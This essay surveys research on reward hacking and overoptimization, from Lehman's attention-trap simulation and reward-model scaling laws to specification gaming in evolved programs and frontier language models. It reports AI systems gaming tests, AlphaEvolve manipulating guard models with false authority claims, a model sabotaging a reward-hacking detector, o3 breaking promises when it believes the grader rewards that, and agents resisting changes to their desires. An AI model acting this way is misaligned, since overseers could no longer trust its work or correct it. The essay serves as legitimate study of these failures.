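Kevin Hall and colleagues published the best-known trial of ultra-processed food in 2019. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* reports that ten men and ten women lived on a hospital research ward for 28 days. They ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and a comparison diet for two weeks, in random order. The researchers matched the meals they served for total calories, calories per gram (counting drinks), protein, fat, carbohydrate, sugar, fiber and salt, and participants could eat as much as they wanted. According to *Ultra-processed foods consumption and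 health-related outcomes*, participants ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while they lost 0.9 kilograms on the comparison diet.

The participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* notes that the trial therefore failed to confirm that people overeat these foods because they taste unnaturally good. The article considers two other explanations, that the foods have more calories per bite and that people eat them faster. The diets were matched in calories per gram with drinks included, so the solid foods could still have differed. Moskowitz's research on soldiers had already shown that people can eat a lot of something without finding it exciting, so intake is a better measure of a food company's sales than of how much reward its customers get.

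Later trials have found smaller or less consistent effects. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025) reports on 55 adults in England who were overweight or obese and normally got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food. The researchers provided each diet for eight weeks, and both followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. Participants lost weight on both diets, 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed one and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. The trial's main outcome was weight, not how much people ate. The results suggest that ultra-processed foods chosen to meet nutritional guidelines don't necessarily make people gain weight.

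Reviewers disagree about how consistent the evidence is. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026) concludes that the trials point toward higher intake and weight, although each had only about 10 to 55 participants and lasted two days to eight weeks. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* (2026) describes an exception in which 43 men living at home ate each of two diets for three weeks, getting about 77% of their calories from ultra-processed food on one and less than 1% on the other. Their energy intake did not differ significantly between the diets. But the researchers assigned the men to either adequate or excess calories and had no objective check on what they ate, so this was a weaker test of appetite than Hall's.

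Even if every trial had agreed with Hall's, the trials would be limited evidence about search, because they group foods by how manufacturers make them, not by how many versions a company tested. A trial puts an ultra-processed loaf of bread in the same group as Cherry Vanilla Dr Pepper, though the bread may have had much less testing.

### An agent that cannot leave the bright squares

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) varies the amount of search in a computer simulation. An agent lives in a world of 64 squares and has five needs, taken from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy. From lowest to highest, they are physical survival, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualization. The agent always works on its lowest unmet need. It remembers the squares it has visited and goes to the most attractive one that serves that need.

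In a supportive world, the most attractive squares also satisfied needs well, and the agent worked its way up the hierarchy. Lehman then added squares that were very attractive but satisfied the need for belonging poorly, to represent products such as social media feeds. With these squares added, the agent met significantly fewer of its needs.

Each need has a level between 0 and 100 and loses 1 point per step. A normal square adds 7 points per step, for a net gain of 6, so it fills an empty need in about 17 steps. A square working at a quarter of the normal rate adds 1.75, for a net gain of 0.75, and would need about 133 steps. But a lower need runs out after 100 steps, even if it starts full. The agent then has to leave to refill it, and its sense of belonging falls in the meantime. So it rarely gets far enough to work on esteem or self-actualization, although it could manage both in a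 better world.

In a second experiment, Lehman used an evolutionary search to modify a supportive world, rather than designing the bad squares himself. The search maximized engagement, roughly the time the agent spent on squares that served its needs. At first, both engagement and the number of needs met rose because the agent spent less time wandering. As the search continued, it favored attractive squares that barely satisfied the agent, because these kept it busy longest, and the number of needs met fell. Worlds optimized for engagement ended with an average of 2.38 needs met, compared with 3.40 in worlds optimized for meeting needs.

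This is a clear example of overoptimization, but the result depends heavily on the agent never learning that a bright square is disappointing. If attractiveness stands for the agent's estimate of a square's value, the bright square is like the red crayon that a toddler bites, and a real learner would soon stop choosing it. If attractiveness stands for reward itself, the agent has nothing to correct, but then the simulation assumes that reward can differ from real benefit, which is part of what the argument is meant to show. Lehman calls the results intuitive given the assumptions, and he kept the agent's behavior fixed partly to emphasize the effect of its surroundings.

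### The missing measurement

No published study appears to vary the amount of searching and then measure how much reward people get from what is found. DarwinTunes came closest, because listeners rated loops from every stage of its run. But it covered only music, and it measured how much people said they liked a few seconds of it. Nobody knows whether a hundred times as much searching for desserts, games or drugs would produce slightly more reward or several times as much.

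## What happens when training searches harder against an AI's reward?

The experiment that is missing for people is fairly easy to run on AI systems. Researchers keep the scoring rule fixed, search harder for high scores, and check whether the results are still any good.

For chatbots, the scoring rule is often a reward model, a neural network that predicts human ratings. A company shows people pairs of answers and asks which they prefer, and the network learns from their choices to score any answer. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. But the reward model has learned from only a sample of answers, and the highest-scoring answers may look nothing like that sample.

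### Choosing the best of n

The simplest way to search against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The chatbot writes n answers to the same question, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The larger n is, the more these answers differ from what the chatbot would ordinarily write. Researchers usually measure the difference by the KL divergence:

distance = average of ln(new probability of an answer / old probability)

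The average runs over the answers that users now get, and the result is in nats. One nat is about 1.44 of the bits that measure selection. For best-of-n, the usual formula is

distance = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The first term is there because picking the best of n makes the chatbot's very best answers n times as likely. The second term corrects for the fact that the winner usually falls a little short of the very best. The distance is about 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

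Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, gives only the largest possible distance. Suppose a chatbot has only two possible answers and gives each half the time. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the distance never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, which rarely come out the same twice.

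### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models to predict the results. Finally, they searched for answers that a small model scored highly and treated the large model's score as the true score.

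At first both scores rose. As the search went on, the small model's score kept rising while the true score peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the distance, these formulas describe the true score well:

best-of-n: true score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at the start, and β sets how strongly the reward model's flaws lower it later. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. With 60,000 answers the true score falls to about 1.16, and with roughly 200 billion it returns to zero.

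Best-of-n is a weak search because the distance grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, and each step starts from the last, so it can move the chatbot much further. It also needs more distance for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using distance to compare the two methods.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after looking at searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models remained more reliable as the search got harder, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. The chatbot's size made surprisingly little difference. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its two scores was about the same.

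That last result is weak evidence against the idea that a more capable AI will exploit its reward function more. But the experiment compared only two chatbots, and neither could have set out to manipulate a reward model. Gao and colleagues caution that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

The researchers mostly attribute the fall in the true score to extremal Goodhart, the failure of a measure outside the range where people checked it. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so a reward model learns to favor length, and the search then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because they only make the true gains smaller than the measured ones.

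### What later work changed

The same problem occurs in some newer training methods that use human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when another AI judges the answers.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of human feedback affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no method can raise average quality by more than

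σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the distance from the original chatbot, M is the number of comparisons people made, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The logarithm appears for the same reason as in the dessert example. Comparisons can only help find the best of the answers compared, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

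With p = 1% and 100,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations. A thousand times as many comparisons raise it to only 5.4. In the first case, searching beyond a distance of about 7.6 nats cannot raise the limit, but it can still do harm. A developer should therefore let the distance grow only with the logarithm of the amount of feedback.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The peak true score closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fit almost equally well, so those results don't establish the exact shape of the curve. The trend held when noise changed about a third of the preference labels.

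The proof assumes that people choose the comparisons in advance. A company can instead keep collecting ratings of its chatbot's latest answers, so that the reward model learns about strange answers as they appear. Gao and colleagues roughly estimate that splitting the same search into k rounds with fresh feedback raises the final true score by βd ln k. This works only if the raters can recognize bad answers.

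### When rare errors are enormous

Developers often try to keep a chatbot close to the original model by subtracting more from its reward the further it moves away. Kwa and colleagues prove that this safeguard can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the chance that an ordinary answer scores above x is 1/x². One answer in a million then scores above 1,000, and those answers average 2,000. If a chatbot gave such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before, its average score would rise by about 20, while its distance from the original chatbot (KL divergence) would be only about 0.08 nats. If it instead gave answers scoring above a million once in every 100,000 responses, its average would rise by the same amount, but the distance would be only about 0.00015 nats. If those high scores are scoring errors, the chatbot's average reward is much higher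 even though its behavior has hardly changed and it is no more useful.

This can't happen with a normal distribution. By the limit above, a distance of 0.08 nats can raise the average by at most 0.4 standard deviations.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be of the safe kind. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers also used an algorithm to search for high-scoring strings of text, but the best one it found was very improbable. A chatbot that gave this string 1% of the time would diverge from the original by more than 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might have found a string that raised the average more.

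In theory, true quality should keep rising if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, so the theory doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, because the features that earn an answer too high a score may also be ones that people dislike.

Capping the reward removes heavy tails. This is reasonable for a chatbot but dangerous for an agent that trades stocks, because capping the penalty for losses would give the agent no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a large one.

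### Fooling the scorer and inventing video games

Most of this evidence concerns useless answers that get a high score. In his discussion with commenters, Byrnes treats such failures as less worrying than an agent that skillfully pursues something its programmers rewarded by accident. A language model pushed too hard against its reward model may end up repeating one word, which is harmless. An agent might instead force its user to exercise all day because the reward function counts exercise. Only the agent's behavior resembles inventing video games, which took a great deal of ingenuity.

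One commenter argued that if training rewards papers that merely look good, it will produce an AI that writes such papers, and the same flaw that makes the AI untrustworthy will keep it from becoming very capable. Byrnes answered that people can hold back the reward until they are sure the work is good. The commenter objected that keeping people involved would lose most of the value of automation. Byrnes replied that people need to check only the final result. For example, an owner could give an agent $100,000 and reward it only after the owner has withdrawn a billion dollars and spent a year checking for wrongdoing. An agent that can learn from such rare rewards must be good at getting real results. The commenter agreed that people can often check results this way, but thought the task would leave many loopholes for an agent able to seize control of the reward.

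Much therefore depends on how often developers can easily check results. Where they can, training should eliminate useless tricks but leave skillful ones, since a skillful agent can pass the check and still do something nobody wanted.

### Sudden shifts

Simulations of traffic, medicine and games provide better examples of skillful reward hacking. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks and trained agents of different sizes on them. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse by the true measure while scoring well on the flawed reward, and in four of those five the change was sudden.

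In one task, an agent controls some of the cars joining a highway. The designers want short commutes but reward high average speed. Small networks learn to merge smoothly, but larger ones stop their cars on the ramp so that highway traffic doesn't have to slow down. Suppose 20 cars on the highway drive at 30 meters per second if no car merges, and all 21 drive at 27 if one does. Leaving that car parked on the ramp raises the average speed from 27 to 28.6, even though its commute never ends.

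Longer training in an Atari game, finer control over the cars and better infection data in a simulated epidemic also lowered the true score in some cases. Like greater size, these changes made the agents more capable. In most of the tasks, the flawed and true rewards rose and fell together, even for trained agents, so a developer who checked that correlation would have felt reassured.

Some of the five failures are debatable, though. In the diabetes task, the larger agents kept patients safer but used more insulin, and they count as failures only because the true reward was cost. Many patients would prefer the larger agents. More capability doesn't always widen the gap between the reward an agent is trained on and the true reward. In the Atari game, an agent rewarded for surviving without shooting also earned more points as it got larger.

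Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had already pointed out in *Specification gaming* that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. The thresholds make this more serious, because testing today's agent may not reveal what a slightly better one would do.

### Programs that evolve around their scorers

Evolutionary computation is the closest machine parallel to cultural search. It breeds programs and designs much as DarwinTunes bred music, but usually with an automatic score in place of listeners. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of such searches surprising the people who ran them.

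In the early 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by average speed. They grew into tall, rigid towers and fell over. Another researcher later scored jumping by how high a creature's center of gravity rose, and some creatures became tall instead of jumping. He then measured the height of whichever block started closest to the ground. Evolution produced a long pole with a heavy head, which kicked off and somersaulted so that its foot swung into the air.

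Programs that repair other programs found similar loopholes. One had to fix faulty sorting software, and the tests checked only that the output was in order. The repair program made the software return an empty list, which counts as ordered. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score.

Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms, wanted to stop a population of them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The survivors evolved to detect the test and stop copying during it. When he made the test conditions random, they evolved to copy faster only some of the time, so many passed. Blind variation and selection produced these behaviors without any organism understanding the test, just as they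 let people improve wheels without understanding them.

The collection doesn't show how common such exploits are, because the editors picked the best stories from 90 submissions. But it does show that a cumulative search can find another exploit after a repair removes the first.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves programs by having a language model rewrite the most promising ones instead of mutating them at random. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). For many of these problems, the evolving programs were search methods, so a single call to the language model could produce a method that tried millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on several.

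The system also exploited faulty scoring. Some problems require a condition to hold everywhere, for example that a function is never negative, but a computer can check only a finite number of points. The system sometimes found candidates that met the condition at those points but broke it elsewhere.

The clearest case came from a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asked two yes-or-no questions and then opened a door. It soon found a logically perfect strategy that should earn $110 every time. The strategy averaged only $83 because the guards, played by small language models, often misunderstood the complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then switched from solving the puzzle to trying to manipulate the guards, with messages falsely claiming the authority to change their instructions.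 Successive versions earned $96, $98, $103 and finally the full $110.

Each version built on a partial success, as a cook might move from sweet milk to ice cream. The search also went beyond blind trial and error, since the language model's notes included a description of the guards as the weak point and a proposal to attack the simulation. In one respect AlphaEvolve was more like a candy company than a consumer, because it produced variants for a separate scorer and did not collect the money.

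Fixing the scorer can take more work than running the search. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to search for a function whose value falls as a procedure in geometry makes real progress. Some early candidates used information that revealed how many steps had passed, so they did little more than count steps. Correcting the scoring setup took more time than any other part of the project.

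### How often do current models do it?

Companies now train language models heavily on programming tasks, where automatic tests can supply the reward. A model can earn that reward by writing good code or by tampering with the tests.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. On a larger and more varied set of software tasks, the rate was 0.7%. METR thinks the rates differed mainly because o3 could see the scoring program in the research tasks. A model's rate of reward hacking therefore means little without a description of the test.

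Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini removed some of this ambiguity in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They changed programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version, and stronger models generally cheated more than weaker ones. The setup encourages cheating, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower.

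Rates can also fall as models improve. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 wrote code tailored to pass particular tests 67% less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, on average across its evaluations. The company had worked on the problem between the two releases, so the measurements don't conflict with the findings of Pan and colleagues, who held the flawed reward fixed while the agents got better. These figures all describe models from 2025, which companies have since replaced with more capable ones.

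In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when cheating earns reward. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to behave badly in situations where doing so earned no reward. When asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the tool in 12% of attempts.

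The researchers supplied the information and chose the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced its bad behavior elsewhere by 75% to 90%, although it kept cheating. The same exploits could leave a model with different habits, depending on how the instructions described them.

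## Would a capable agent try to maximize its reward at all?

In the experiments with reward models and evolving programs, the training procedure kept whatever scored highly, regardless of any goals the chatbots or simulated creatures had. The argument about future agents also assumes that the agent itself will use its skill to search for reward, as a cook searches for a better dessert. A capable agent that searches for something else may never encounter its own superstimuli.

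Pursuing reward can mean two things, though. In the comments on *Physics of RL* (2026), a post about when training produces models that think about reward, Byrnes returns to the fitness agent. One such agent might take control of its reward signal and set it to its maximum. Researchers call this wireheading, after electrodes like those in Olds and Milner's rats. Another agent might want exactly what the reward function scores, and force the user to exercise forever under threat of death. People who love ice cream are more like the second agent, because they want the ice cream and most of them have never thought about their reward signal. So the argument could hold even if no agent ever cared about reward for its own sake.

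### What a bite of pizza teaches

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that trained agents mostly won't care about reward for its own sake. He expects few to be reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without pizza to pizza without reward.

Suppose someone goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite produces reward, and her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby." Almost none of those thoughts were about reward, so she grows fonder of pizza and her friends but not of reward itself. If she had been thinking "this will really activate my reward circuitry," her brain would have strengthened that thought instead, and with enough repetition she could become a reward optimizer.

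Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in the bin. The robot may understand what the button does, but its training has strengthened thoughts about trash, so it judges plans by what happens to the trash. It can also foresee that pressing the button itself would train it to keep doing so and leave the room dirty, which gives it a reason to avoid pressing it.

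Turner argues that training agents by selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want high reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, for example, but most people don't make that their goal in life. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a target, and the target is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the target.

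Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually learn the behavior that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume very thorough exploration. If people learned that way, everyone would eventually seek out cocaine, even on the other side of the world, because its reward is so high. A real agent that tried every possible action would soon die.

A small calculation shows how much depends on exploration. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for trash and would get 100 for pressing the button itself, and it presses the button with probability p. Under a common learning rule, the average push toward the button is proportional to

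p × (1 − p) × (100 − 1)

If p is one in a billion, the push is almost zero. In a million tries, the robot has only a 0.1% chance of pressing the button even once, and until it does, it learns nothing from the 100 points. A p this low protects the robot from stumbling on the button, but protects it much less if the robot deliberately experiments with anything that might raise its reward.

Turner's main evidence is that people usually don't wirehead. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people could get the electrodes if they wanted them. Drugs are a better test because they are cheap and easy to take, and most people never try heroin, which supports him. But Turner also guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. So people seem to want reward to some extent, alongside many other things.

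Turner also later added a note limiting his argument to methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly after each reward, without a model of the world to plan with. *When is reward ever the optimization target* relays an objection from the writer Gwern Branwen that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. The agents Byrnes worries about are planners, so Turner's narrowed argument doesn't cover them.

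Turner has since dropped one step of his argument. In 2022 he assumed that an agent early in training would know nothing about reward, so it would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before their reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step into rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He also says that most reward hacking consists of finding unintended solutions to a task, such as writing the expected test answers into the code. This distinction is important for wireheading, but it offers little reassurance about superstimuli, because a superstimulus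 would be an unintended solution that scores very well.

### Too much learning and too little

Byrnes agrees with Turner that an agent doesn't automatically want whatever its reward function scores highly. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he explains why he still expects a capable agent to end up wanting something close to that.

Byrnes imagines an agent with two learning processes. One learns about the world and finds plans. If someone tells you that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, that process updates your knowledge without changing your desires. The other process, which he calls sculpting, updates desires, as when the child came to expect more from candy bars.

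In the fitness case, sculpting might begin when the agent reminds its user to take a walk, the step count goes up, and the agent comes to value reminders. Later it discovers that shaking the tracker produces far more steps. The reward is higher than it expected, so it comes to value shaking the tracker more than reminding the user. Now that it wants high step counts by any means, it looks for other ways to get them. The learning process reinforces flaws in the reward function just as it does the parts the programmers intended, so the longer it runs, the more closely the agent's desires fit both. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting.

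An obvious remedy is to stop updating the agent's desires while it keeps learning about the world. Byrnes thinks stopping the updates after a set time would be too crude, because the agent may learn bad desires first. For example, it might learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people," since people get annoyed only when they notice they've been misled.

He is more interested in blocking some updates and allowing others. Programmers could find the agent's concept of human flourishing, turn it into a very strong desire, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. He thinks human compassion may work in a similar way, with the brain updating its sense of what is good and bad for other people only when they are present. That would explain why someone who gains from wronging an absent friend, and never gets caught, doesn't usually learn to feel fine about it.

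But an agent can also be under-sculpted. If its desires freeze early, it keeps whatever it happened to want at the time, which may depend on accidents of training. A deeper problem is that concepts like flourishing are fuzzy, and new technology will create cases that nobody had in mind. A person can consult her own feelings about such a case, while an agent without similar feelings has to extend the concept some other way, perhaps badly. Byrnes offers no solution and describes the choice between over- and under-sculpting as picking your poison. However, only the over-sculpted agent is likely to look for superstimuli.

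### The drug nobody tries

An agent can also limit how reward shapes it. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to get addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, in which an agent avoids certain situations because it foresees that they would change what it wants. The reader who never bought World of Warcraft, expecting to get hooked, did the same thing.

Suppose a woman expects 10 points from an evening with friends and −20 from an evening on an addictive drug, because she has seen what the drug does to people. In fact it would give her 100 points of reward. She spends the evening with her friends, and the next one too. Her estimate of the drug stays at −20 however long she lives, since she never has an experience that would correct it. Now suppose she takes the drug once. With a learning rate of ½, as in the candy example, her estimate becomes

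−20 + ½ × (100 + 20) = 40

That is four times what she expects from her friends.

On Turner's view, this case shows why reward need not become an agent's goal. The woman learned to care about her friends, her work and her health, and those concerns decide whether she takes the drug. She can understand exactly how it works without becoming any more tempted. Byrnes accepts all of this, and even expects a capable agent to resist changes to its desires by default, since most goals are easier to reach if the agent keeps them. For example, a man who has spent years on nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him perfectly content with the world as it is. An AI could go further than a person in resisting such changes by editing its own learning process.

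Turner and Byrnes disagree mostly about how often a capable agent will exploit a flaw in its reward function for the first time. Byrnes thinks that an agent able to run a company or do original science must explore widely, so it will find many of these flaws. He also points out that refusing to explore is good for the programmers only if the agent's existing desires are good, since an agent can protect bad desires the same way.

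The drug is the easiest case for Turner's argument because its danger is well known. People don't refuse a first taste of ice cream for fear that it will change their desires, and people who buy fake oxycodone pills containing a nitazene don't know that they are trying one. When a market makes a product 5% more tempting each year, no single step looks like a decision to become a different person. Deliberate incomplete exploration protects an agent only from rewards that it recognizes as dangerous before trying them. A more capable agent will recognize more of these dangerous rewards, but it will also encounter more rewards that nobody has seen before.

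### Choices that the reward function does not score

The commenter whose objection prompted Byrnes's thought experiment had a good reply. He argued that ice cream and video games may be new, but they are familiar enough for the human reward function to score them. He was more worried about choices it can't usefully score, such as what kinds of sentient beings to create if people ever turn the stars into cities. Someone might conclude that all sentient minds matter, whatever they run on, or that only flesh-and-bone humans do. He said the reward function doesn't "hit back" in either case.

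The argument about superstimuli is limited because learning from reward can't favor either of two options that earn the same reward. Similarly, natural selection could not choose between two reward functions that differed only on candy bars, which did not exist yet. The agent's choice will depend on how it reasons and what it happened to learn earlier, so two agents with identical reward functions could build very different cities.

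Byrnes usually answers that trying a thing corrects a misplaced goal, but there are exceptions for acts that can't be undone and for things the agent never tries. The commenter's example may well be an act that can't be undone, because a galaxy full of the wrong cities would be hard to reverse. Byrnes also doubts that the human reward function contributes so little. He thinks merely believing a computer program is suffering can trigger compassion, and with it a negative reward. He does agree that nobody can write a reward function that would evaluate AI reliably all the way to superintelligence.

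### Why varied training might favor thinking about reward

Turner conceded in 2022 that training an agent on a broad range of tasks might strengthen its thoughts about reward, because tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets have reward in common. *Physics of RL*, from March 2026, models a similar idea mathematically.

In the model, an AI trains on many tasks at once. On each attempt it either reasons about how to get reward or relies on skills specific to the task. An AI that reasons about reward might ask what the tests will check before it writes any code. If p is the probability that it reasons about reward, G is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it doesn't, then

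expected reward = p × G + (1 − p) × L

Training raises p when G is greater than L, at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(G − L). G and L also rise with practice, and each rises faster the more often the AI uses that approach. Each approach has its own learnability, which sets how quickly practice improves its score. Both can eventually reach a perfect score, so the AI could in principle master everything without ever thinking about reward.

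Suppose p starts at 1%, G at 0.6 and L at 0.4. The expected reward is 0.402, and the push toward reasoning about reward is only about 0.002. The AI relies on task-specific skills 99% of the time, so those skills get nearly all the practice. If L reaches 0.6 before p has grown much, and G has barely moved, the push disappears. On a single task, then, reasoning about reward has to outperform task-specific skills for long enough to become common. It can do this by starting with a large advantage that those skills are slow to close, or by improving so quickly with practice that it overtakes them.

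More tasks change the race because learning can carry over from one task to another. Asking what the grader will reward, for example, is useful for both mazes and sonnets. Suppose there are 100 tasks like this one, and each passes on a tenth of its push toward asking that question to every other. The push on each task is then 1 + 99 × 0.1, or about 11, times as strong. L rises no faster than before, because skill at solving mazes doesn't help with sonnets.

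The post calculates how many tasks it takes for reasoning about reward to become dominant. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more tasks it takes, but with enough tasks it still becomes dominant. Making it ten times rarer multiplies the number of tasks needed by a roughly constant factor. Simulations with up to 10,000 tasks of varying difficulty and similarity showed the same general pattern, as long as reasoning about reward helped on average and carried over at least as well as other skills did.

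The argument depends mostly on that condition. If reasoning about reward helps no more than knowing the task does, the model gives no reason to expect an AI to reason about reward. Readers of the post added that such reasoning takes effort, which an AI might do better to spend on the task. Arithmetic also carries over between many tasks without causing concern. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, such as treating the two kinds of skill as completely separate, and proposes testing the model on small AIs in which researchers can set the quantities themselves.

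### Same behavior, different motives

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a broader framework, the behavioral selection model. They ask which patterns of thought training would keep. A pattern that leads to high reward in training is likely to survive into the finished AI, regardless of why it does so.

Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes several motives that could survive training. An AI might want reward, or want its current way of thinking to carry over into the finished product. It might be what Mallen calls a schemer, which has an unrelated long-term goal and seeks reward only to keep its influence until it can pursue that goal. Or it might have what he calls a kludge, a jumble of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering users and writing expected answers into code. If these AIs are all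 perfectly adapted to training, they behave the same way there, so a programmer who watches only that behavior can't tell them apart.

In a new environment, a competent reward-seeker would look for creative ways to get reward as they became available, much as people moved on from honey to candy, while a kludge would probably keep flattering and hardcoding. So even a very high rate of reward hacking is only weak evidence that an AI would discover strange new rewards, unless researchers know what causes the hacking.

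Mallen warns that the model leaves out reflection, which may shape an AI's motives more than selection does. It also leaves out culture. Much of what people want comes from the culture they grew up in, and he expects AIs to change their motives after training too, once they can remember more and communicate better with one another.

### Models that think about the grader

Researchers can check some of this directly, because many language models write out their reasoning before they act. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examines this reasoning during part of o3's training, before any safety training. As reinforcement learning went on, the model reasoned more and more about how someone might be grading or monitoring it, even when the task description didn't mention this. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which it remarked that it was probably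 being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on tests of that kind. On one task where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, the share of answers that mentioned grading or oversight still rose steadily. More recent OpenAI models have shown the same trend.

A model may think about a grader without obeying it, and may do this thinking without writing it down. In one test, where the model could falsify records, safety training cut this kind of reasoning from 54.9% of answers to 2.7%, and misbehavior from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

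Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test this without relying on what a model writes. They changed what the model believed about its grader and watched whether its behavior followed. First they made two copies of a model. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy read the reverse. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

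grader gap = share using single quotes in the first copy − share in the second

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader's preference, negative if it follows the leadership's, and near zero if it ignores both. The researchers chose matters of style because a model has no other reason to care about them.

They applied the method to four stages of the same o3 training run, using three such features and 14 sets of tasks. As training went on, the model increasingly tended to follow the grader over the leadership, the users or an invented European law. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of those three and left the grader out. This suggests the model hadn't simply become more obedient to whoever appeared in the documents.

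The effect was much more striking for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model was therefore more honest than before when it believed the grader valued honesty, and more dishonest when it held the other belief. A programmer who tested it while it held the first belief would have thought it had improved.

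Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on tasks where tampering with the tests was rewarded. On one coding feature, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

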